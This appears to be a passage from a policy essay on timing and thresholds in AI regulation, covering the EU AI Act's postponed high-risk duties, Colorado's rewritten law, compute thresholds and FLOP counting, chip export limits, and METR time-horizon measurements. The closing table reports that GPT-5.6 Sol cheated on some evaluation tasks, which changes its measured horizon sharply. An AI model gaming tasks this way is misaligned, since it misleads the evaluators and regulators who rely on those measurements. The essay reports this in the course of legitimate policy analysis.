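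EPA closed part of the gap by revising the treatment it required, which took years. EPA (1994) proposed stronger treatment requirements to account for *Cryptosporidium*, five years after the original rule. EPA (1998) then set a health goal of zero for the parasite and required plants that filter their water to remove 99 percent of the parasite. It also tightened the limits on the cloudiness (turbidity) of filtered water, which is easy to measure and can reveal a failing filter. EPA (2006) still relied on treatment techniques, along with monitoring and reporting.

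Someone therefore needs to keep checking a practice rule against outcomes. Illness among customers, occasional large samples and tests of the source water can all show that a required treatment no longer works, even if none of them is precise enough to enforce a daily limit. Similarly, diesel cars passed their laboratory test for years, and the problem became clear only when researchers measured their exhaust on the road. Rules that require audits or safety cases from AI developers have the same weakness unless someone first shows that those practices reduce harm.

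Requiring a practice can also hold back better methods, because a plant gains nothing legally from a treatment that is safer but not on the approved list. The surface water rule therefore lets suppliers prove that an alternative works. *Final LT1ESWTR Implementation Guidance* (2004) states that a supplier may use another type of filter if pilot studies or other evidence show that, combined with disinfection, it consistently stops 99.9 percent of *Giardia* cysts and 99.99 percent of viruses. The supplier has to demonstrate this once, under conditions where it can be measured, and can then rely on the simpler daily checks.

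## The EU's postponed duties for high-risk AI

Like the American rule for surface water, the EU's AI Act relies more on required practices than on numerical limits. Its longest list of requirements applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit assessment, education, law enforcement and migration. Annex I lists EU product laws, and through them the Act covers AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

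A company that provides such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, make sure people can oversee it, and make it accurate and robust. The company also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for developing, testing and monitoring its products. Before selling the system, the company must put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the requirements. For some systems, a government-approved outside body must do this assessment.

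These requirements are broad. The Act does not specify, for example, how much test data a maker of recruitment software needs, or how far the software's error rates may differ between men and women. EU product law usually leaves such details to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, firms that follow it gain a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume they meet the requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise.

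Firms don't have to use the harmonised standards, but if they comply in another way, they have to persuade an assessor or inspector that their method is good enough. A standard therefore helps with both compliance and measurement, because the firm knows what to do and the inspector has something definite to check.

### Why the preparations were late

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It gave the lack of harmonised standards as a main reason, along with national governments' delays in choosing the authorities and assessment bodies that would apply the Act. The Commission was also still preparing guidelines on which systems count as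 high-risk and how to meet the requirements.

The Commission did not explain why the standards were late. One likely cause is the timetable, since the first high-risk duties were due to apply only two years after the Act entered into force in August 2024. The subject probably also made the work harder, because engineers have long experience of specifying what makes a lift safe but much less of specifying adequate human oversight of a program that ranks job applicants.

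The delays in the EU came largely from public authorities and standards bodies, whereas American carmakers in the 1970s had asked for more time because their own technology was not ready. The Commission's main argument for postponing the duties was that firms would spend more if they tried to comply without standards. It estimated that the whole proposal, which contained many other changes, would save between €297 million and €433 million.

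### The Commission's trigger

The proposal would have replaced the fixed starting dates with a procedure:

1. The Commission would adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available.
2. The duties would start six months later for Annex III systems and 12 months later for products under Annex I.
3. If the Commission made no decision, or made it too late, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

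For example, a decision on 1 March 2027 would have started the Annex III duties on 1 September 2027 and the product duties on 1 March 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the date for Annex III systems, because the longstop date would have passed before the six months ended.

Unlike the Coast Guard's reserved ballast water standard, these duties could not stay suspended indefinitely. They would apply on the longstop dates at the latest, and the trigger could only make them apply sooner.

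The Commission would have had to answer a much vaguer question, because the proposal did not define "adequate". According to its recitals (the introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons), the measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission itself adopts) and Commission guidelines. The Commission could therefore have tried to start the duties based on its own guidelines, before any standard was finished, or waited for a complete set of standards.

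The trigger also covered only measures to support compliance, although the recitals cited the late setup of national authorities as a reason for delay. The Commission could therefore have declared firms ready while some countries still had nobody to inspect them.

### How Parliament and Council replaced it with dates

Parliament and the Council kept the longer timetable but removed the procedure, so the former longstop dates became the starting dates. Parliament voted for the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) reproduces it with the changes marked. The European Parliament (2026) notes that the agreed text corresponds to the final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

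| | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The signed text, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), repeats the Commission's reasons for postponing the duties. It adds that guidance and standards need to arrive in time, partly so that authorities in different countries don't interpret the rules in conflicting ways. It tells the Commission to ensure that the supporting measures are in place in due time, for the sake of "legal certainty" and to avoid further delays. Having these measures in place had been a condition for starting the duties, and it is now a task for the Commission. But this instruction appears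 in a recital, and the duties will start whether or not the Commission carries it out.

Legislators set deadlines for some of the guidance. The Commission must explain by 1 August 2027 how the Act fits with the product laws, a year before the product duties start. Its guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties start. The Commission's proposal would normally have given firms six months after the supporting measures were ready, so firms may have less time than the Commission thought they needed, even if the guidance arrives on time.

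According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a note by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, six days before the original Annex III duties would have begun. Although a delay was widely expected, a cautious company had to keep preparing for the August deadline until the last weeks.

Reopening the Act also let legislators loosen some of its other rules and tighten others. They moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and into the separate law on machinery. They also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and gave existing image and text generators four months to start marking their output instead of the six the Commission had proposed. By contrast, when Congress reopened the American carmakers'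 schedule, the carmakers mostly gained relief.

### Readiness against certainty

The case for the trigger is that duties should start when firms can find out how to meet them. If they start earlier, a cautious firm may spend heavily on procedures that the eventual standard does not require, while a careless one may do very little and claim the law was unclear. National authorities may also reach different conclusions about the same product. Unlike the fixed date, a trigger could also have started the duties before December 2027 if work on the standards had gone well.

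However, firms would have had to plan without knowing the date. If the trigger had become law in July 2026 and the Commission had acted at once, the Annex III duties would have started in late January 2027, but they could have started as late as December 2027. Six months' notice is short for a company that has to redesign a product and find an assessor, so it would probably have had to prepare for the earliest plausible date.

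The Commission would also have had a conflict of interest. It requests the standards, writes the guidelines and, under the proposal, would have judged whether they were adequate. Firms would have lobbied it to find gaps, and groups worried about discrimination would have lobbied it to ignore them. Whoever lost might have gone to court, as Paris, Brussels and Madrid did over the Commission's allowance for error in exhaust tests. The yearly reviews of exhaust instruments only had to estimate a number, so they were much better suited to a single official decision than the trigger was.

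Another objection is that companies send experts to the committees that write standards, so under a trigger they could have gained time if the committees worked slowly. Under a fixed date, slow work leaves companies with duties and no agreed way to meet them, which gives them a reason to finish the standards. But the Act also had fixed dates before August 2026, and the standards were still late. Legislators then postponed the dates, which gave companies more time anyway.

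The fixed dates will therefore hold only as long as legislators are willing to keep them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension, since the law does not link the duties to the publication of standards. That advice is sensible under the current law, but if important standards are still missing in mid-2027, firms will be able to make nearly the same argument that won the first postponement.

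The Commission did not publish a formal assessment of these alternatives. It called its amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully test and compare. But a trigger and a fixed date were two such options, and Parliament and Council chose differently from the Commission within eight months.

### Systems that escape during the delay

The postponement will have effects after 2027, because under the Act, systems already on the market when the duties start have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The recitals apply this rule to a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sold one copy before that date can go on selling identical copies without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

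A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can still sell the same tool to private employers in 2032 without complying, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 has to comply from the start. The American exhaust limits, by contrast, covered every new car, so a manufacturer could not avoid them by continuing to build an old model.

Each month of delay adds to the number of exempt systems. Companies that know the exact date also know how long they have to release a product under the old rules. The effect will depend on what authorities treat as a significant change. Companies update software often, so a strict reading could end many exemptions quickly, but a lenient one would reward firms for leaving old designs alone.

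### What the EU deferred

This schedule did not depend on how capable AI had become. A simple program that scores loan applicants can be high-risk, while a far more capable model may not be if nobody uses it for a listed purpose. The Act's compute threshold for the largest general-purpose models belongs to a separate set of rules, which already applied when the Commission made its proposal.

The EU postponed the duties because the means of complying with them were unfinished. Finishing that work requires committees to agree on procedures and governments to appoint officials, not a scientific advance like the one needed to count living viruses in ballast water. Deciding that the standards were ready also would not have shown whether anyone could detect a dangerous ability in a model. The Omnibus is therefore a useful precedent for timing duties such as documentation and quality control, but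 a weak one for a limit on what a model can do.

### The standards in late 2026

The first harmonised standard arrived after the original starting date. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin the Irish law firm published on 2 December, reports that the Commission has listed EN 18286:2026 in the Official Journal. The standard covers quality management systems, and providers who follow it are presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act.

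That leaves most of the work unfinished. Article 17 covers a company's procedures, but a firm with a certified quality system may still sell a recruitment tool that treats women unfairly. Firms also need standards for the requirements on the AI system itself, such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

Products will need a further layer of standards. Under the Omnibus recitals, the Commission is to ask the standards organisations for documents that combine the AI requirements with those of the product laws, so that a medical device maker, for instance, can avoid testing and documenting the same thing twice. The organisations are to base these documents on the harmonised AI standards, so a delay in those standards could also delay the product standards, which may put pressure on the 2028 date.

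The way the standards organisations work has also drawn criticism. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, pressed the Commission to make the process more open. The details of the high-risk duties depend heavily on these standards, so people outside the committees have good reason to want to know who writes them.

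The slow progress suggests that dropping the trigger made little practical difference. Even if the Commission had declared the measures adequate on 2 December 2026, with a single standard listed, the Annex III duties would have started only six months before the date now fixed in law. If it had waited for standards on most of the requirements, the longstop date might well have come first.

### Colorado's postponements

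Colorado also delayed a law on "high-risk" AI systems, but did not make the new date depend on standards or a review. Its AI Act of May 2024 was due to start in February 2026. Legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The delay gave businesses more time and let legislators reconsider the law.

Colorado's legislators then abandoned most of the original law. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original was due to start, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the dropped duties, none of which ever took effect. Companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems every year.

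Colorado's new law applies when automated tools materially influence important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. Companies must tell people when they use such a tool, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, and offer a chance to correct personal data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. An official can check fairly easily whether a company sent a notice, but checking whether it took reasonable care against discrimination would have been much harder. Colorado thus dropped the duty that was hardest to measure, whereas the EU kept its requirements and is still working out how firms should meet them.

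Companies that prepared early lost part of their investment. The new law drops the legal defence that the 2024 law offered to firms that followed a recognised risk management framework and found and fixed their own violations. The D.C. Circuit had worried about the same risk in the car case.

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) still gave that date on 18 November. Enforcement may start later because the AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court, and both sides agreed to an order that bars the state's attorney general from bringing enforcement actions for a set period.

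The detailed rules were also unfinished shortly before the date. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) describes a revised draft of 6 October that was open to comment until the hearing on 26 October. That day, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for the rules' obligations to start at least 12 months after the state publishes the final version. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, and Crenshaw objected that such a promise would not bind later enforcement decisions.

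The Chamber's request resembles the EU's abandoned trigger, but it would depend on the rules being published, which anyone can verify, rather than on an official judgement that they were adequate. Without a latest possible start date for the obligations, any delay in finishing the rules would postpone the obligations by the same amount.

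## Compute thresholds and the clauses for revising them

The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but left its duties for general-purpose models in place (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, 2026). The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. Whether 10²⁵ FLOP is still the right threshold remains an open question.

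The Act includes a clause for revising that number, as did two Californian bills that used 10²⁶. These clauses differ from the schedules for car exhaust and ballast water because the number already applies while officials decide whether to raise or lower it. If the review is late, companies remain subject to the old threshold instead of having none.

### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

Under the Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Legislators presumed that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets this test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the presumption works. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training begins. The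 provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence and comply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model equally capable. These procedures let officials correct the result for a single model without changing the threshold.

Under Article 51(3), reproduced in Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a measure by which the Commission changes details of a law on its own, unless Parliament or the Council objects. The cities that sued over exhaust tests had disputed the Commission's power to loosen a limit set by legislators, but here legislators granted the power in advance.

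The clause sets no date for revising the threshold, and the Commission judges when a change has become necessary. The Commission's guidelines say it is "empowered" to adjust the threshold, while its *General FAQ* says it "must adjust" the threshold when necessary.

The clause mentions two developments that could justify a change, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and they can justify moving the threshold in opposite directions. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026, so a threshold meant to cover models with that ability should fall. Suppose also that cheaper hardware lets the leading developers use four times as much compute every year. Their largest models would use 64 times as much in 2026 as in 2023, so a threshold meant to cover only the leading developers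 should rise from 10²⁵ to about 6 × 10²⁶.

The Act's definition favours the second aim because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. The Commission does not read it as a fixed level of ability. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, also recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Erben, Negele and colleagues, who wrote it, think tracking a fixed level of ability gets harder as algorithms improve. But a model does not become safer because others have overtaken it. If the leading models of 2023 could do serious harm, a model with the same abilities could do the same harm in 2026, unless people had become better at defending against it.

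### The calls to raise the number

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments that September. It preferred to keep this technical update separate from its wider simplification of digital laws, where it could have become part of a larger political bargain.

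In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which might have reduced the reliance on compute. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months.

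The Commission does not appear to have acted by December 2026. In mid-November, after checking the official consolidated text, Holistic AI described Article 51 as unchanged since adoption. Enforcement therefore began with a threshold chosen for the models of 2023.

A lower compute threshold was much easier to change. The Commission also uses compute to judge whether a model counts as general-purpose, and its draft guidelines proposed a figure below the present 10²³ FLOP. It raised the figure after consultation because it had decided that some of the small models on which it based the first proposal were research projects that the law was not meant to cover. The Commission could make this change alone because the figure appears only in guidelines, which do not bind providers or the courts. The 10²⁵ figure has the force of law, so changing it takes a formal act that companies and governments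 will contest.

### SB 1047 and the agency that could have reset the number

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have combined a power to revise its thresholds with a deadline. AGORA's copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), shows that until 2027 it would have covered a newly trained model if the training took more than 10²⁶ operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Developers of covered models would have needed a written safety protocol, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut the model down.

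Under California's *SB 1047*, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figure from 1 January 2027. According to the bill's official digest, the agency would have had to issue regulations by that date and every year afterwards, with approval from a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency adopted nothing in time, the original definition would have stayed in force until it did. A deadlock on the board would therefore have benefited anyone content with the original figure, but it would not have left developers without a rule.

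The agency had no power over the $100 million test, as Inside Global Tech points out, and that would have limited what it could do with the compute figure. The Nvidia H100, a faster successor to the A100, can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. If it averages half that speed in training, it performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 56 million chip-hours. The price of an hour then decides whether the bill applies:

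| Assumed price per chip-hour | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Covered above 10²⁶? | Compute that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $112 million | yes | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
| $1.50 | $84 million | not until the cost passes $100 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| $1.00 | $56 million | not until the cost passes $100 million | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |

As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have raised the effective threshold every year without anyone deciding to. The agency could have raised the threshold further but not lowered it, so it could not have covered cheap models if better algorithms had made them dangerous.

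### SB 53 and the yearly recommendation

California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*).

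By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Under the section, reproduced as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must consider new technology, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. It then makes recommendations, which it sends to the legislature, according to the state's register of required reports, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

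The recommendations are not binding. Only the legislature can adopt a change, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, and it need not vote on one. Earlier drafts of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust definitions by regulation. Legislators removed that power as one of several concessions to opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also dropped independent audits due to start in 2030 and raised the revenue figure from $100 million.

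| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶, with a cost test | 10²⁶, with a revenue test for most duties |
| Who can change it | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | state agency, with a board's approval | legislature only |
| When they must consider it | "when necessary" | by 1 January 2027, then yearly | by 1 January 2027, then yearly |
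| If nobody acts | number stays | number stays | number stays |

The Commission can change its threshold but has no deadline for doing so. California's Department of Technology must report on the SB 53 threshold by a set date, but it cannot change the number itself. Reports on California's ballast water limits led to votes because legislators had to act to stop a new limit from taking effect. A report on SB 53 doesn't put them under the same pressure, because the existing threshold stays in force if they do nothing.

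### What providers have to count

A threshold in FLOP is only as clear as the rule for counting them. For many large language models the Commission accepts a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

*C* is training compute, *P* is the number of parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, used in training. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to correct the parameters, so *C* ≈ 6*PD*. Providers may instead calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, top speed and average utilisation.

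Either method covers the main training run. The harder cases come from everything around it, and for these the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines apply the rule as follows:

| Computing used for | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and the provider's own fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) | yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider discards | yes |
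| Training another model whose parameters the provider merges into this one | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | no |
| Training the larger model from which a distilled model learns | no |
| Training a separate model that only scores answers | no |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | no |

The list does not mention reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training shifts its parameters towards the attempts that score well. The compute used for those shifts clearly counts, because the Commission includes any compute that directly contributes to updating parameters. Providers should probably also count the compute used to produce the attempts, since the model learns from them, but an explicit sentence would have settled the question, which matters more as developers rely more on this method.

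Under a separate rule, a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider with duties of its own only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach this threshold.

### A model that the counting rule puts over the line

Consider a model with 300 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens of text. The main training run takes 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add 0.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total so far is 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold.

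Some of the training text was synthetic, though. An older model with 500 billion parameters generated 2 trillion tokens, and the company kept the best tenth. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one, so generating all 2 trillion took 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Treatment of the synthetic text | Total (FLOP) | Presumed to carry systemic risk? |
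|---|---|---|
| Private, counting all samples (the Commission's rule) | 1.12 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| Private, counting only the samples kept | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | no |
| Publicly available | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | no |

The model has the same abilities in all three rows. The Commission excludes public synthetic text because providers may be unable to tell it from other public text. That makes sense for text they collected from the internet, but the exclusion as written also covers text they generated themselves. A provider slightly over the threshold might be able to get below it by publishing its synthetic data, although the Commission could still designate the model.

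Providers' estimates are also allowed to be off by up to 30 percent of the figure they report. If a provider reports 9.2 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵. For any report between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be on the other side of the threshold. The pass mark in the EU's exhaust rules took instrument error into account, whereas for compute the Commission relies on the provider's "best judgement" and asks it to document its assumptions. The tolerance is reasonable for a first filter that may soon have to rise by a factor of ten or more, but it gives companies near the threshold some room to choose which side of it they report.

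### Distillation and computing at the time of use

In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Suppose a developer uses a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train to produce training data for a model with 30 billion parameters. Training the smaller model on 4 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Even if generating the data takes another 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is about a sixth of the EU threshold. The smaller model may gain much of the larger one's skill, but its count includes none of the compute used to train the larger model.

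Counting the larger model's training compute as well would cause the opposite error. A model small enough to run on a phone would then be counted as exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP whenever it had learned from a leading model, even if it had gained only a fraction of that model's abilities. No simple rule for attributing compute would reflect how much the smaller model learned.

Thresholds based on training compute also do not count the computing done when a model is used, which helped OpenAI's o1 outperform earlier models. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 10¹⁴ operations, and one with 50,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning takes about a hundred times as many, but the training total is the same for both. A regulator could not simply add this computing to the total, because it depends on how customers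 use the model after release.

Erben and colleagues conclude that the link between the compute used in the main training run and capability has weakened. They point to reasoning at the time of use, synthetic data, models that learn by playing against themselves, and updates so frequent that it is hard to say when a new model begins. They still consider training compute the best measure available before deployment.

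CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, objects that single-number thresholds depart from the AI Act's original technological neutrality. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models late, after ChatGPT appeared. A threshold tied to one way of improving models becomes less useful when developers find others, which is a good reason to have a revision clause. But changing the 10²⁵ figure would not correct a count that leaves out the computing that matters. The Commission would have to address that by using its power to add other indicators.

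### How much outsiders can check

Anyone reviewing these thresholds needs to know how much compute current models use, but developers publish little of this information. Erben and colleagues found that, among the companies that had built reasoning models by 2025, only the Chinese firm DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute. They based much of their advice on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

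Models that anyone can download are easier to assess. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade-press article, cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 405B. For the model's 405 billion parameters, the formula gives about 15.6 trillion training tokens, which others can compare with what Meta has disclosed. For closed models such as GPT-4, the article reports only estimates. The public probably knows no more about most of the leading models of 2026.

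The Commission has better information, because providers above the threshold must report their compute estimate to two significant figures and describe their method. But those reports do not cover models just below the threshold, which a reviewer would need to examine before deciding to lower it. California's Department of Technology may have to base its first recommendation largely on outside estimates.

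### Counting chips instead of training runs

The US government chose a unit that is easier to verify when it restricted remote access to American chips. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule aimed at companies in China and certain other countries that rent computing power abroad. According to a law firm's account in the National Law Review (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate "total processing performance". The rule was due to take effect three days after its release, with public comments open until 19 January 2027.

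A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is about 15,800. The limit therefore corresponds to about 750 H100s.

A cluster of 750 of these chips is small for training. Running at half their top speed, they would take about ten months to perform 10²⁵ operations. SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster required a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, more than 130 times the combined top speed of these 750 chips.

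Regulators probably chose this unit partly because exporters can calculate it. A seller can look up a chip's score and multiply it by the number of chips, but cannot know which models a customer will train or what those models will be able to do. Expressing the limit as performance also keeps it from loosening when chips improve. For a chip four times as fast as the H100, the limit falls to about 190 chips.

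The number of chips is easy to establish, but finding out who uses them is difficult. Data centres that share computing resources or workloads are counted together, and access through an intermediary counts too. Exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership, and must treat missing information as a warning sign. A centre can also become subject to the rule after delivery, when it takes on a new customer. A company could still evade the limit by hiding its owners or spreading its work across centres that appear unconnected.

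The rule excludes computing used only for certain commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest videos or products. Like a training threshold, the hardware limit doesn't account for what the computing is used for, so regulators had to add a criterion based on purpose.

### Thresholds based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose placing duties on large developers instead, which would avoid much of this counting. A company that spends heavily on AI research remains covered whether it trains one large model, distils ten small ones or makes its models reason for longer. Spending and revenue also appear in accounts that auditors already check. Many of the duties concern the whole company anyway, since security against theft and incident-reporting procedures protect all its models.

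The main reply is that revenue and research spending are proxies too. A new laboratory with rich investors and no sales would fall below a revenue threshold while it trained a leading model. A research-spending test would catch that laboratory, but it could miss a small team that cheaply improves a powerful model released by someone else. It could also cover a large company whose AI research carries little risk, unless the law then examined what the company was building.

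SB 53 sets thresholds for both training compute and revenue, and a developer must meet both before most of the law's duties apply. A new laboratory without revenue would therefore avoid most of them, however large its model. So would a company with billions in revenue that had only trained models below 10²⁶ operations, even if it had distilled them from a competitor's best model. Applying the duties to developers that meet either threshold would close both gaps, but would also cover more companies that pose little danger. The Department of Technology could recommend that change, since its yearly assessment covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". But legislators raised the revenue threshold fivefold while negotiating the bill and may be reluctant to weaken it.

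## Whether dangerous AI capabilities can be measured against a threshold

A law could avoid disputes over counting compute by limiting what a model can do. It would then need a test whose result an authority could defend against a developer's challenge. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long skilled humans take to do the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons mainly on software tasks. In biology, researchers have run a randomized trial to measure how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work.

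### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if two people need 4 and 9 hours, the task counts as √(4 × 9) = 6 hours long. It estimates the length of tasks for which it has no reliable timings. The model then attempts each task six times using a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns their results.

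The next step, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, is a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of task length. One way to write the fitted curve is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b(ln t − ln h))) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 percent horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which (t/h)^b equals one quarter:

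80 percent horizon = h ÷ 4^(1/b)

For a model with *h* = 16 hours and *b* = 1, the curve predicts:

| Task length for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent success. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its horizon at 80 percent success as 4 hours. A law that specified "a time horizon of 16 hours" without a success rate would therefore be ambiguous by a factor of four. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

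The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

### A law with a 16-hour limit

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. The table applies that limit to METR's estimates for four models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January announcement of its current set of tasks (METR, 2026) and predate a small correction in March. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The three readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from an evaluation METR published in June (METR, 2026).

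| Model | Best estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Best estimate reaches 16? | Low end reaches 16? | High end reaches 16? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | no | no | no |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5 to 66 | no | no | yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 | 8.5 to 55 | yes | no | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | no | no | yes |
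| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | yes | no | yes |
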